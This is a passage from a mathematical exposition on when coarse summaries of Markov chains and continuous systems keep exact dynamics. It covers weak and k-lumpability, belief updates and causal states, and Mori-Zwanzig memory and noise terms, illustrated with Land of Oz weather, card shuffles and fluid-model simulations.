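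Some vectors in V have entries that add up to zero within every block. They represent shifts of probability inside blocks, like the shift from snow to rain in the previous section. The lumped process is a Markov chain exactly when one step of the full chain keeps these sums at zero for every such vector. Strong lumpability requires this of all shifts inside blocks, but Gurvits and Ledoux require it only of those in V, because two observers with the same present summary and different pasts never differ by a shift outside V.

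If the three-state chain starts in state 1, V consists of combinations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/3, 2/3). The only combination that adds up to zero in both blocks is zero, so the test passes. If the chain starts in state 2, the first step gives (0, 1/6, 5/6), and combining this with the start (0, 1, 0) gives (0, 0, 1). V therefore contains the shift (0, 1, −1). One step turns this shift into (−7/8, 1/24, 5/6), which changes the probability of state 1, so the test fails.

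A computer can build V by adding vectors until nothing changes, which takes at most N − 1 rounds for N states. Peng recounts that Abdel-Moneim and Leysieffer published an incorrect condition in 1982. Rubino and Sericola gave a counterexample in 1989 and, in 1991, an algorithm for finding all suitable starting distributions.

An irreducible chain can eventually get from any state to any other. For such a chain, Crane and colleagues show that the suitable starting distributions form a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces, or its equivalent in other dimensions), so any mixture of two suitable distributions is also suitable. All suitable distributions give the same lumped matrix. If any exist, the long-run distribution is one of them, a result that goes back to Kemeny and Snell, so testing that distribution is enough to determine whether a summary is weakly lumpable. For the three-state chain,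 the suitable distributions are those in which state 3 is twice as likely as state 2, with any probability for state 1.

If a chain is not irreducible, different starting points can give lumped Markov chains with different rules. Crane and colleagues describe a pentagon with numbered corners and a front and a back face. At each step it either stays where it is or makes a fifth of a turn, and the observer sees only the number at the top. The number goes down by one at each turn if the front is showing and up by one if the back is showing. Either start gives a Markov chain. If the starting face is random, the lumped process isn't Markov, because the first turn reveals the direction of all the later ones.

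### A shuffle that frustrates card counters

Weak lumpability is more than a choice between strong and exact. Crane and colleagues have an example with four cards, a queen, jack, ace and king, again with the top card as the summary. We can take these four moves to be equally likely:

- leave the deck alone;
- reverse it;
- move the third card to the top and the top card to the bottom, leaving the second card in place and putting the old bottom card below it;
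- do the same, but with those two middle cards in the opposite order.

Before the first shuffle, a friend tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the middle two cards. Every card is then equally likely to be the next top card, whatever the observer has seen so far. The current top card stays on top with probability 1/4, the bottom card replaces it with probability 1/4, and the third card replaces it with probability 1/2. Each of the two middle cards is equally likely to be third, so each has a 1/4 chance of becoming the top card.

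Whenever the top card changes, the old one goes to the bottom, so the observer learns which card is there. This doesn't help predict the next top card, because the bottom card is no more likely to rise than either of the middle cards. The order of the middle two would help, but the observer never learns it. The summary therefore closes only with equal probabilities for one hidden distinction and constant odds for another, and it is neither strongly nor exactly lumpable.

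The general theorem covers random walks on groups. A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the rearrangements of a deck, and the walk applies a randomly chosen one at each step. For irreducible walks, Crane and colleagues replace the search for a linear space with a search for an idempotent, which is an element that equals its own square. In the card example it is the coin-toss swap, since doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The theorem requires three things of it:

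1. Applying the swap to the starting distribution leaves the distribution unchanged.
2. After a swap and then a shuffle, a second swap makes no further difference to the distribution.
3. A swap before the shuffle gives the same probabilities for the next top card as thoroughly mixing the three lower cards would.

The lumped process is Markov exactly when some idempotent built from rearrangements of the lower cards meets all three. (In general these idempotents may have negative or complex coefficients, so they don't all describe something that a dealer could do.)

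The coin toss matters. Suppose the deck starts in the order queen, jack, ace, king. If the queen is on top after each of the first two shuffles, both shuffles must have left the order unchanged, since every other move sends the top card to the bottom. The jack is still second, so it cannot be on top after the next shuffle. Someone who knows only that the queen is on top after the second shuffle should give the jack a 1/8 probability of being on top next. Remembering the earlier top card therefore improves the prediction, even though the shuffle is the same.

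### Changed starts and resets

The three-state chain shows how far a forecast can go wrong. Start it in state 2 and suppose that it stays in the block {2, 3}:

| Steps since the start | Odds of state 2 to state 3 | Probability of moving to state 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 : 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 : 5 | 35/48, about 0.73 |
| 2 | 19 : 20 | 35/78, about 0.45 |
| 3 | 34 : 95 | 665/1,032, about 0.64 |

The 7/12 rule gives 0.58 every time. The true values approach that number, alternating above and below it, and the first visit to state 1 eliminates the error because the observer then knows the full state.

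Other systems take much longer to recover. With the top-to-random shuffle and a deck in a known order, a card counter keeps some advantage until the original bottom card reaches the top. By then the dealer has inserted every other card below it at random, so the order of those cards is uniformly random. For 52 cards this takes about 235 shuffles on average. If the dealer restored the original order every 100 shuffles, the counter's advantage would almost never run out.

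Resets can also make a rule permanently wrong. Suppose an operator checks the three-state chain before every step and moves it to state 2 whenever it is in state 3. Both states are in the same block, so the reset doesn't appear in the record. But once the chain enters {2, 3} it never leaves, and the true probability of moving to state 1 is 0 instead of 7/12. If the operator resets the chain only half the time, the probability is 7/24 at the first step after entering the block and 35/102 at the second. The summary then has a different rule and is no longer Markov.

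If the operator is counted as part of the system, the transition probabilities have changed, and a forecaster who knew about the operator could include the resets in the full model. A forecaster who has only the summary and a rule learned while the chain ran undisturbed cannot do this. The rule was accurate under those conditions, and a longer record from them would only have made the forecaster more confident in it.

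A strongly lumpable summary keeps the same rule even when something moves the system between states within a block. In Oz, someone could turn rain into snow every night, and the probability of nice weather after a bad day would still be 1/4. Resets that move the system to another block appear in the record, and the same rule applies from the new value. Strong lumpability doesn't protect the rule against changes in the transition probabilities out of a block. When a summary is only weakly lumpable, its rule also depends on whatever keeps the odds inside each block steady. Anyone who plans to use that rule after a restart, a repair or a change of operator therefore needs to know whether those odds will stay the same.

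## What the next summary value depends on when the condition fails

If a summary is neither strongly nor weakly lumpable, the probabilities of the states inside a block depend on how the system reached that block. An observer who remembers earlier summary values can work out these probabilities and will forecast better than one who looks only at the present value. We can do the calculation by hand for "snow or not" in the Land of Oz.

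### Days since the last snow

Snow is a block of its own, so a snowy day tells the observer the exact state, and nothing earlier matters. If the next day is snowless, it is either rainy or nice. Both follow snow with probability 1/4, so the odds are 1 to 1, and the chance of snow on the following day is

1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8.

Suppose that day turns out snowless too. The observer carries the probabilities forward one day, drops the share that went to snow, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Rain and nice weather both lead to rain with probability 1/2, so rain gets 1/2. Of the two, only rain can lead to nice weather, so nice weather gets 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Rescaling gives 4/5 for rain and 1/5 for nice weather, and the chance of snow falls to 4/5 × 1/4 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.3. Repeating these steps gives the rest of the table.

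| Snowless days since the last snow | Odds of rain to nice | Chance of snow next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 2 | 4 : 1 | 3/10 = 0.300 |
| 3 | 5 : 2 | 9/28 ≈ 0.321 |
| 4 | 14 : 5 | 6/19 ≈ 0.316 |
| Limit | 2.732 : 1 | 0.317 |

A forecaster who knows only that today is snowless must use the long-run average of 1/3 every time. The true chance swings above and below its limit because Oz never has two nice days in a row. If yesterday was probably nice, today is probably rainy, and tomorrow has a better chance of being nice.

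These values never settle down exactly. Write r for the odds of rain to nice weather. After another snowless day, rain gets 1/2 whatever r was, and nice weather gets a quarter of the old probability of rain, r/(r + 1). The new odds are therefore

r' = 2 + 2/r.

Two successive odds are equal only if r = 2 + 2/r, whose only positive solution, 1 + √3, is irrational. But r starts at 1 and the rule keeps it rational, so r never equals 1 + √3. The chance of snow is 1/4 + 1/(4(r + 1)), so it changes whenever r does.

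No finite number of past days is enough for an exact forecast. For any k, a snowy day followed by k snowless days and a snowy day followed by k + 1 snowless days give records with the same last k values but different chances of snow the next day. The title of *On Chains of Infinite Order* refers to processes of this kind. One pair of records can show that a lumped process is not Markov. Confirming from its own probabilities that it is Markov requires checking infinitely many conditions, as Strasberg and Esposito (2018) point out in *Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates*.

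The dependence on the past fades fast, however. Each further snowless day shrinks the gap between the chance of snow and its limit of 0.317 to a little over a quarter of its previous size, and after ten such days the gap is no more than one millionth. Even the difference between the third and fourth rows of the table would be hard to detect in data. An observer who estimated both chances by counting would need about 770,000 days of records, more than 2,000 years, before the difference was twice its standard error.

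### When a few past values are enough

In an order-k chain, the next value depends on the last k values and nothing earlier. Geiger and Temmel define strong and weak k-lumpability by asking for an order-k chain where the original definitions ask for a Markov chain. They give an example with the blocks A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}:

| Present state | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | To state 4 |
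| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

From state 1, the system never leaves block A in one step, but from state 2 it does so half the time. The summary therefore isn't closed. When the system is in A, forecasting the next block requires the probability that it is in state 2.

If the current and previous values are both A, the chain came from state 1 or state 2. Both lead to states 1 and 2 in the ratio 3 to 2 (0.6 to 0.4 from state 1, and 0.3 to 0.2 from state 2), so the chain is now in state 2 with probability 0.4, and its chance of leaving A is 0.2. If the previous value was B, the ratio is 4 to 1, so state 2 has probability 0.2 and the chance of leaving A is 0.1. If the current value is B, the chance of moving to A is 0.25 regardless of earlier values.

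The last two values are enough to give the chance of leaving A, whatever the starting distribution, because the odds inside A depend only on which block the chain was in one step before. A forecaster who knew only the present value would use the long-run average chance of leaving A, 2/11 or about 0.18, which is wrong in both cases.

The observer in this example never finds out whether the chain is in state 1 or state 2, and memory is short because old information stops mattering. Memory can also be short because a few summary values reveal the full state, which happens when only one path through the full states fits a given starting block and the values that follow it. Geiger and Temmel report such a lumping, with k = 2, for a model of text in which each letter depends on the one before.

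They also prove a test for strong k-lumpability. The test starts the chain from its long-run distribution and compares two forecasts of the next summary value. One uses only the last k summary values, and the other also uses the exact full state at the beginning of that stretch. The summary is strongly k-lumpable exactly when knowing the full state never improves the forecast. In the example with k = 2, knowing whether the chain was in state 1 or state 2 one step ago doesn't help, since both give odds of 3 to 2.

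Using more past values can also make it unnecessary to assume a particular starting distribution. One of Geiger and Temmel's summaries is weakly but not strongly lumpable, so the current value is enough only for some starting distributions, but the last two values are enough for all of them. An observer who doesn't know whether the odds inside the blocks have reached their steady values could therefore use the two-value rule for that summary.

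We can turn any order-k chain into a Markov chain by treating each run of k consecutive values as a state, as Kemeny and Snell did with pairs of days. A summary with m values then needs up to m^k states. This works only if the summary's next value depends on a fixed, finite number of its past values. Gurvits and Ledoux's rarity result also covers summaries of higher order, as Geiger and Temmel note, so finite memory is about as rare as closure.

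### Dependence that does not fade

In another example from Geiger and Temmel, two states in the same block, b1 and b2, can each repeat, with different probabilities. A long run of b1 looks the same in the record as a long run of b2. The two states also have different chances of moving to another block, so an observer who sees a long run has too little information to forecast when it will end. The lumped process has no finite order, whatever the starting distribution.

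For a numerical example, let blocks A and C have one state each, and let B = {b1, b2}. From A the chain moves to b1 or C with equal probability, and from C it always moves to b2. At each step it stays in b1 with probability 0.9 and in b2 with probability 0.8, and when it leaves either state it returns to A.

After a run of B's, the chance that A comes next is 0.1 if the value before the run was A, and 0.2 if it was C. This holds whether the run is five B's long or five hundred, so a forecaster who looks back only a fixed number of steps will sometimes miss the value before the run. Very long runs are rare, which limits how much a short window adds to the average error, but their rarity doesn't improve the forecasts made during them.

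Yet the observer only needs to remember which block came before the current run, so the number of past values that can matter is a poor measure of how much memory an exact forecast needs.

### The belief over full states

A better measure starts from the observer's uncertainty about the full state. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain that an observer sees only through some function of its state, which may include noise. A lumped process is the noiseless case. The noisy case can be reduced to the noiseless one by including the noise in the state. For example, if a weather station in Oz misreports snow one day in ten, the full state can be the pair of actual and reported weather, with the report as the summary. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, note that functions of Markov chains and general hidden Markov chains produce the same class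 of processes.

Let b(x) be the probability that the observer gives to full state x after seeing the record so far. These probabilities together are the observer's belief. If the next summary value is B, the new belief in each state y of B is

b'(y) = Σ b(x) p(x, y) / Σ b(x) p(x, B),

with both sums taken over all x, and it is zero for states outside B. The numerator runs the chain forward one step, and the denominator is the chance that the observer had given to B. This is what we did by hand for the snowless days, where the whole belief came down to the single number r.

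As in the proof of Kemeny and Snell's condition, the past can affect the forecast only through the probabilities in the belief b. The next belief depends only on the present belief and the new summary value, so an observer who stores b can delete the record and still make the same forecasts. David Blackwell proved in 1957 that the sequence of beliefs is itself a Markov chain, even when the sequence of summary values isn't.

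Beliefs also explain why the past fades in Oz and not in the example with b1 and b2. Jurgens and Crutchfield use a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff's about how fast an update brings two different beliefs together. It measures the distance between two beliefs by the difference in the logarithms of their odds. Consider two snowless days in a row, and write down the probability of each path that stays snowless:

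| From | To rain after two snowless days | To nice after two snowless days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Nice | 1/4 | 1/8 |

For a positive table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), let φ be the smaller of ad/bc and bc/ad. By Birkhoff's theorem, the update multiplies the distance between any two beliefs by at most (1 − √φ)/(1 + √φ). Here φ is 2/3 and the factor is about 0.10. Two observers who disagree about whether today is rainy or nice will keep at most about a tenth of that disagreement after two more snowless days, as long as neither was certain at the start.

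The theorem requires the table's entries to be positive, at least after some number of steps. In the other example, the chain can't move between b1 and b2 without leaving the block, so the table for a run of B's has zeros off the diagonal however long the run lasts. Two observers who disagree about b1 and b2 therefore stay exactly as far apart as they started.

### Causal states as the smallest exact memory

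The belief can contain more than the observer needs. Suppose someone knows that the Oz chain started in rain and then sees only the summary "nice or not". If the next two days aren't nice, the probability of rain goes from 1 to 2/3 and then to 5/9. The chance of nice weather the next day stays at 1/4 throughout because this summary is closed, so the observer could forget these changes.

Causal states remove this excess by grouping past records that give the same probabilities for every possible future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal state predicts the future as well as the entire past does, and that any other classification of pasts that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory. They also proved that any classification that matches the causal states in both prediction and memory is the same classification, except perhaps on records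 that have zero probability.

One construction resembles partition refinement, applied to histories instead of states. It first groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next value, then splits the groups by the probabilities of the next two values, then three, and so on. Some splits may come late, because two histories can give the same probabilities for the next value but different ones for the value after it. A forecaster who needs only the next value could sometimes merge such histories, but would lose information needed for later forecasts.

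An observer can also update a causal state without going back to the record, because the present causal state and the next value determine the next causal state. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls this property unifilarity.

The examples so far have very different numbers of causal states:

| Summary | Causal states | Past values needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Nice or not" | 2: nice, not nice | 1 |
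| Geiger and Temmel's four-state chain | 3: B, A after B, A after A | 2 |
| The chain with b1 and b2 | 4: A, C, B after A, B after C | No finite number |
| "Snow or not" | Infinitely many: snow, and each number of days since snow | No finite number |

(In the fourth causal state of the b1 and b2 chain, "after" refers to the block before the current run of B's.)

The last row is a case of a more general theorem about renewal processes, in which independent random waiting times separate successive events. Snow in Oz is a renewal process because each snowy day starts the process afresh. *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (2014) proves that the causal states are exactly the counts since the last event, unless the waiting time has an upper limit or eventually follows a special regular pattern. Oz isn't an exception, because the chance of snow gets closer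 to its limit with each day without snow but never reaches it, so no two counts give the same forecast.

The causal states of "snow or not" are countable because snow keeps recurring and reveals the state each time. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state source with the same feature, where one of the two symbols reveals the state and the belief otherwise depends on the time since that symbol appeared. If no summary value ever reveals the state, as with the unreliable weather station, different records can keep leading to different beliefs forever. In general there are then uncountably many beliefs, too many to list even in an infinite sequence. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) says that Blackwell found finite or countable sets of beliefs only in very specific cases.

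*Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) discusses mess3, a hidden Markov model with only three states. Each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The causal states form a Sierpinski gasket, a fractal made by removing the middle of the triangle, then the middle of each remaining piece, and so on without end.

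An observer can't store a point of such a set exactly but can round it. According to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), the memory required grows without limit as the rounding gets finer, at a rate equal to the set's information dimension. If that dimension is 1, each halving of the rounding error requires about one more bit.

### What "no exact reduced dynamics" means

When a summary isn't closed, it has "no exact reduced dynamics" only in the sense that no rule using its present value alone gives the right probabilities for every record and every start. A rule that uses the summary's whole history always exists, because an observer can use that history to update a belief about the underlying state and forecast from it. Geiger describes this as a trade-off, in which lumping reduces the number of possible values but makes each value depend on values further back in time.

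Using the history rule may take as much computation and memory as simulating the full system, or more. The belief update requires the forecaster to know the full transition matrix and keep a probability for every state the system might be in. For the network of 100 agents with two possible opinions, that could mean storing 2^100 probabilities, whereas simulating the network requires storing only 100 opinions.

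Even the smallest exact memory can be larger than the full state. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure its size by the average information, in bits, needed to say which causal state the process is in. For "snow or not" this is about 2.7 bits in the long run, while today's full weather takes only about 1.5 bits and would give a better forecast. The memory is larger because someone who sees only the summary has to keep track of a belief about rain and nice weather, which can take many more values than the three the weather can take.

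*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison part of a theory of coarse descriptions. It defines one set of causal states from the summary's own past and another from the full system's past, each keeping only the distinctions that affect the summary's future. For "snow or not", the set defined from the full system's past has three members, one for each kind of weather, while the set defined from the summary's past is infinite. A modeller with access to the full system may therefore do better to add a variable to the summary than to lengthen its memory.

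A rule without memory can also be exact if it changes with time. Suppose we only want the chance of snow on each future day and won't look at the record in between. If the chain starts in rain, the chance of going from no snow to snow is 1/4 on the first step, 1/3 on the second and 0.325 on the third. If it starts in nice weather, the chances are 1/2, 1/4 and 0.35. The list for the actual starting state gives the correct probability of snow every day. Strasberg and Esposito write down the equivalent rates for continuous time and explain that they are inconvenient because they depend on the starting state and finding them requires solving the full dynamics first, so they don't provide a closed description.

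Approximate rules are often much simpler. In Oz, a forecaster can count snowless days up to three and use 0.317 as the chance of snow after any longer run. This rule needs only five forecasts, including the one for the day after snow, and its error is never more than about 0.0012.

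## Projection in continuous systems: memory and noise terms

Someone who records only whether it snows in Oz forecasts better by using earlier days as well as the current one. In a system that changes continuously, we can write this dependence on the past as a term in an equation. Two variables are enough to show where this term comes from.

### Eliminating one of two variables

Suppose x and z change at the rates

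x' = ax + bz

z' = cx + dz,

and the summary keeps x and drops z. Parish and Duraisamy (2016), in *Non-Markovian Closure Models for Large Eddy Simulations Using the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, introduce the subject with this pair. The aim is an equation for x that doesn't contain z.

If we treat the history of x as known, we can solve the second equation. At each earlier time s, x contributed to z at the rate cx(s), and by time t that contribution has grown or shrunk by the factor exp(d(t − s)). The starting value z(0) has changed by the factor exp(dt). Adding everything up gives

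z(t) = z(0) exp(dt) + c ∫ exp(d(t − s)) x(s) ds,

where the integral runs from 0 to t. Substituting this into the equation for x' gives

x'(t) = ax(t) + bc ∫ exp(d(t − s)) x(s) ds + b exp(dt) z(0).

The Markov term, ax(t), depends only on the present value of x. The integral is the memory term. Its memory kernel, bc exp(d(t − s)), determines how strongly the value of x at time s affects the rate of change of x at time t. The last term, b exp(dt) z(0), is the noise term. The equations are deterministic, but someone who sees only x doesn't know z(0) and has to treat its effect as noise.

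If b = 0, the memory and noise terms both vanish and x is closed, as the kernel condition for linear systems requires. If c = 0, the memory term vanishes but the noise term stays, so two systems with the same x can still move differently. Past values of x are still useful in this case, because the observer can use them to find x' and then solve x' − ax = bz for z.

For a pendulum with small swings, the memory kernel never decays. In suitable units the pendulum's position x and velocity z satisfy x' = z and z' = −x, so a and d are zero and the kernel is always −1, which gives the position an hour ago the same weight as the position a second ago. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (Wang, Benner and Heiland, 2026) also uses this system, the harmonic oscillator, as an example, and derives the three terms for any number of variables. Matrices then replace the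 four coefficients, and the kernel is A₁₂ exp(A₂₂(t − s)) A₂₁. From right to left, A₂₁ gives the effect of the retained variables on the dropped ones, the exponential describes how the dropped ones evolve among themselves, and A₁₂ gives their effect back on the retained variables.

### When the dropped variable is fast

Let a = −1 and b = c = 1, and let d be negative. Without coupling, x would decay at rate 1 and z at rate |d|. With coupling, they decay more slowly because some of what x contributes to z feeds back into x.

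With d = −10, the kernel gives most of its weight to very recent values of x. Their average age is 0.1 time units, and x changes by less than a tenth in that time. We can therefore replace x(s) by x(t) and take it out of the integral. What remains of the integral soon settles at 1/10, so

x' = −x + x/10 = −0.9x.

This is a closed equation with a decay rate of 0.90, close to the two original equations' exact slow decay rate of 0.890. With d = −2, the same approximation gives a rate of 0.50, but the exact rate is 0.382. Once only the slow decay is left, x falls to about 15% of its value over five time units, while the approximation predicts 8%.

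The approximation fails in the second case because x is decaying, so its past values were larger than its present one. If x decays at rate λ, its value u time units ago was exp(λu) times its present value. The memory term is then x/(|d| − λ), not x/|d|. The difference is small only if λ is small compared with |d|, meaning that x changes slowly compared with z.

We can improve the approximation by treating x as linear in time over the recent past, which replaces x(s) with x(t) − (t − s)x'(t). The equation is still closed.

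| d | Rate with no memory | Instantaneous memory | Straight-line past | Exact slow rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.890 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.382 |

The unknown initial value of z also matters less when z is fast. Suppose x starts at 1. If d = −10, x after one time unit is 0.41 when z(0) = 0 and 0.45 when z(0) = 1. If d = −2, the corresponding values are 0.51 and 0.79.

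A gap between fast and slow variables therefore makes a summary nearly closed. States that share a value of x may start with very different values of z, but a fast z soon settles near a value that x determines. (Markov chains that rarely move between groups of states can be nearly closed for a similar reason.) The gap doesn't help with forecasts over times shorter than z needs to settle, because at the first instant x' is −x + z(0), however fast z is.

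Chorin and Stinis, in *Problem Reduction, Renormalization, and Memory*, describe the limiting case in which the dropped variables change much faster than the retained ones. The memory then shrinks to the present instant and the noise can be modelled as independent kicks, so the retained variables follow an ordinary stochastic differential equation. They complain that much of the literature assumes this limit without saying so, although Alder and Wainwright had demonstrated long memory in a typical physical system decades earlier.

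### The Mori-Zwanzig identity

Most systems of interest are nonlinear, and we can't solve for the dropped variables as we did for z. Chorin and Stinis explain with billiard balls why memory still appears. Suppose a table holds many balls and we want to describe the motion of only the first three. The second ball hits the seventh, which later hits the third. The third ball's path then depends on where the second ball was at the earlier collision. If we tracked the seventh ball, we could get this information from its position, but since we track only the first three, we have to get it from their past.

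The general result comes from statistical mechanics and has the names of Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig. Write x for the list of retained variables, z for the dropped ones, and Rⱼ(x, z) for the true rate of change of the retained variable xⱼ. The projection P replaces any function of the full state by its average given the retained variables, using some assumed distribution for the dropped ones. The identity is

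xⱼ'(t) = (PRⱼ)(x(t)) + ∫ Kⱼ(x(t − s), s) ds + Fⱼ(t),

with the integral again running from 0 to t.

The Markov term PRⱼ is the average rate of change given the present retained values. The true rate usually differs from this average, initially by Fⱼ(0) = Rⱼ − PRⱼ. The memory and noise terms come from following this difference over time.

For any function g of the full state, let Lg be its rate of change as the system runs. LF then says how the difference changes, and part of that change is predictable, on average, from the retained variables. This part is PLF. The orthogonal dynamics remove it at every instant and let F evolve only through what is left:

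F' = LF − PLF.

The removed part at lag s is the kernel, K(x, s) = PLF(s). It depends only on the retained variables, so we can collect these parts in the identity as an integral over the past values of those variables. The remainder is the noise term. Its average given the starting values of the retained variables is always zero, and in this sense it is orthogonal to every function of those starting values.

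In the two linear equations, if the average of z is zero whatever x is, the Markov term is ax and the starting difference is bz. The rate of change of bz is bcx + bdz. The orthogonal dynamics remove bcx and keep bdz, so z evolves as if it had no input from x. This gives the noise term b exp(dt) z(0) and the kernel bc exp(ds), as before.

The memory and noise terms come from the same calculation, so a modeller can't choose them separately. In many physical systems the memory kernel is built from correlations between the noise at different times, a relation physicists call a fluctuation-dissipation theorem. *Data-driven Mori-Zwanzig modeling of Lagrangian particle dynamics in turbulent flows* (2025) remarks that modelling papers often overlook this dependence.

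The division into three terms depends on the average we choose, though their sum doesn't. Let d = −2 again, and suppose that z starts at 0.618x on average instead of zero. If we write z = 0.618x + w, the two equations become

x' = −0.382x + w

w' = −2.618w.

The Markov term now has the exact slow rate, there is no memory term, and the only other term is the noise from w(0). If w(0) is zero, x obeys an exact closed equation, but not for other starting values. This resembles a weakly lumpable chain, where the right odds inside each block stay constant over time.

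### An exact equation that saves no work

Chorin and Stinis stress that the identity is exact and that its memory and noise terms follow from the original equations rather than being added by hand. Because the identity only restates those equations, it doesn't make them easier to solve. To find the kernel we have to solve the orthogonal dynamics, which involve every dropped variable. In the linear case this means computing the exponential of a matrix with one row and column for each dropped variable. In the nonlinear case F is a function of the whole starting state, so its equation is a partial differential equation with as many dimensions as the full system has variables.

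One approximation averages over the dropped variables and keeps only the Markov term. Chorin and Stinis report a test of it on two oscillators with a nonlinear coupling. The retained variables are the position and velocity of one oscillator, and the other oscillator's initial position and velocity are drawn at random from a thermal equilibrium distribution. If we run the full system many times and average the results, the expected position of the first oscillator swings less and less, because its known starting state becomes less useful for predicting where it is. The averaged equations have a conserved energy of their own, so their solution keeps swinging forever. They are more accurate at first than equations that set the dropped variables to zero, but they are wrong in the long run.

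Several approximations keep some memory with less computation. If the kernel decays quickly, a modeller can ignore everything older than some memory length. Parish and Duraisamy show that for stable linear systems this length is proportional to the inverse of the decay rates of the dropped dynamics, which is 1/|d| in the two-variable example. If the kernel hardly decays, the "t-model" replaces the integral with the integrand's current value multiplied by the elapsed time t, which gives bctx(t) in the example.

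Many systems lie between these extremes. Chorin and Stinis say that without a separation of scales, memory generally decays about as fast as the solution, and that when they wrote, nobody knew how to handle such cases well. Their treatment of the two oscillators required a lot of preparatory computation, which may be worthwhile only for someone who has to solve the same equations repeatedly.

### Measuring the kernel in a simulation

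Simulating the full system and estimating the kernel from the results shows directly how long memory lasts. Gouasmi, Parish and Duraisamy (2016) did this in *A Priori Estimation of Memory Effects in Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems* for two equations that describe how a quantity varies along a line. They split each solution into waves of different lengths and kept only the longer ones in the summary.

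The Burgers equation is a simple model of a fluid in which waves steepen and viscosity smooths them. The summary kept 64 waves out of about 1,000. For each kept wave, the missing contribution was its true rate of change in the full simulation minus the rate computed from the kept waves alone. The dropped waves started at zero, so there was no noise term and the memory integral had to account for all of this contribution.

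To estimate the kernel, Gouasmi and colleagues replaced the orthogonal dynamics with ordinary differential equations that a computer can solve. This replacement is exact for linear systems but is an assumption for nonlinear ones. They integrated the estimated kernel over the past and compared the result with the true missing contribution. The two agreed very well on average over the retained waves, but that average mostly reflects the shortest retained waves, where the missing contribution is largest. The method underestimated the missing contribution for the longest waves.

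The estimated kernel oscillated and died away within a limited time. Keeping more waves shortened the memory, roughly according to a power law. This is expected from the two-variable example, because the omitted waves are then shorter and faster.

The other test used the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, whose solutions are chaotic, with 32 retained waves. The estimates were better overall and the memory was shorter than for Burgers. These results support the idea that a short window of the past can be enough, but Gouasmi and colleagues didn't build a reduced model with such a window or test its forecasts. Their method also takes a lot of computation, equivalent to about one full simulation for every two time steps, or around 1,000 full simulations for the Burgers run.

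### Small memory terms can matter

Ignoring the dropped variables can be unsafe even when they contain almost nothing. Price and Stinis (2018), in *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction*, found this for the Korteweg-de Vries equation, a model of waves in shallow water. They measured the squared size of each wave component, called its mass. When they retained 20 components, less than 0.08% of the total mass ever left them. The Markov term alone keeps all the mass in the retained components, so it gets this quantity almost exactly right.

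Price and Stinis compared each model with the full solution at time 100. Once the models with memory retained enough components, they forecast the wave itself far more accurately than the model without memory. A tiny error in the rate of change can add up over a long run, so the amount that leaves the retained variables is a poor guide to how much the memory matters.

The comparison somewhat favours the models with memory, because they had coefficients fitted to the full solution and the memoryless model did not. The models with memory were unstable without adjustment, so Price and Stinis multiplied the memory terms by coefficients fitted to the full solution up to time 10. Still, the fitted models stayed accurate for ten times as long as the fitting period, which suggests that they captured something real about the dynamics. Each took more computing time than the full equation, and Price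 and Stinis present them as a way to study memory rather than as a faster solver.

### Learning the kernel from data

Many researchers are trying to learn the memory term from records of the retained variables. One approach reverses the derivation at the start of this section. There, eliminating one variable produced an exponential kernel, so a modeller who finds an exponential kernel can replace it with one extra variable. A sum of several exponentials requires several extra variables. In both cases, the enlarged system has no memory term.

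Russo, Durán-Olivencia and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning as closure for irreversible processes*, trained a small neural network to fit kernels of this form. In one test, they retained only variables describing a single particle in a bath of identical particles, and measured how the particle's velocity correlated with its later velocity. A model without memory reproduced this correlation only on average. A kernel with one exponential was fairly accurate but drifted at long times, and a kernel with two matched the full simulation to within 1%.

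Russo and colleagues also tested the kernel under conditions different from those they had fitted it to. They started the particle far from equilibrium and compared the predicted distributions of its position and momentum with the true ones. Including memory reduced the error by up to about half, but the kernel was no longer nearly exact.

Other methods don't assume a shape for the kernel. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026), a review of methods for studying how molecules change shape, describes one that computes the memory at each lag from measured correlations and the memory at shorter lags. A model without memory has to use long time steps, so that the effect of the dropped variables has time to fade. In tests on a simple model system and on a small helical molecule that switches between left-handed and right-handed forms, including memory cut the required step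 by about a factor of ten, which lets the model describe faster events.

In *Physics-informed traditional and generative Mori-Zwanzig-reduced models for multiscale systems*, Williams, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) returned to the Burgers equation, but used machine learning to choose the patterns that make up the summary. They estimated the kernels from full simulations, then ran the reduced model from an initial condition they had not used in the estimation. Its average error was 2.9%, compared with 6.6% for the Markov term alone. The advantage disappeared towards the end of the run, possibly because their memory term depended only linearly on the retained variables. The memory integral also needed time steps about 100 times smaller than those of the full simulation, a serious drawback for a model meant to save computation.

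Williams and colleagues also improved on the Markov term by training a generative model, of the kind that produces images from random noise, to supply the memory term. *Inverse problems for history-enriched linear model reduction* (2026) lists further neural methods, including recurrent networks that process the past step by step. *Memory-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Generalized Langevin Dynamics* (2026) notes that extra variables can often account for the history when the reduced equation and its hidden variables are known. Someone who has only a record of the summary has to infer both, and can check the result only for the lags and conditions that the record covers.

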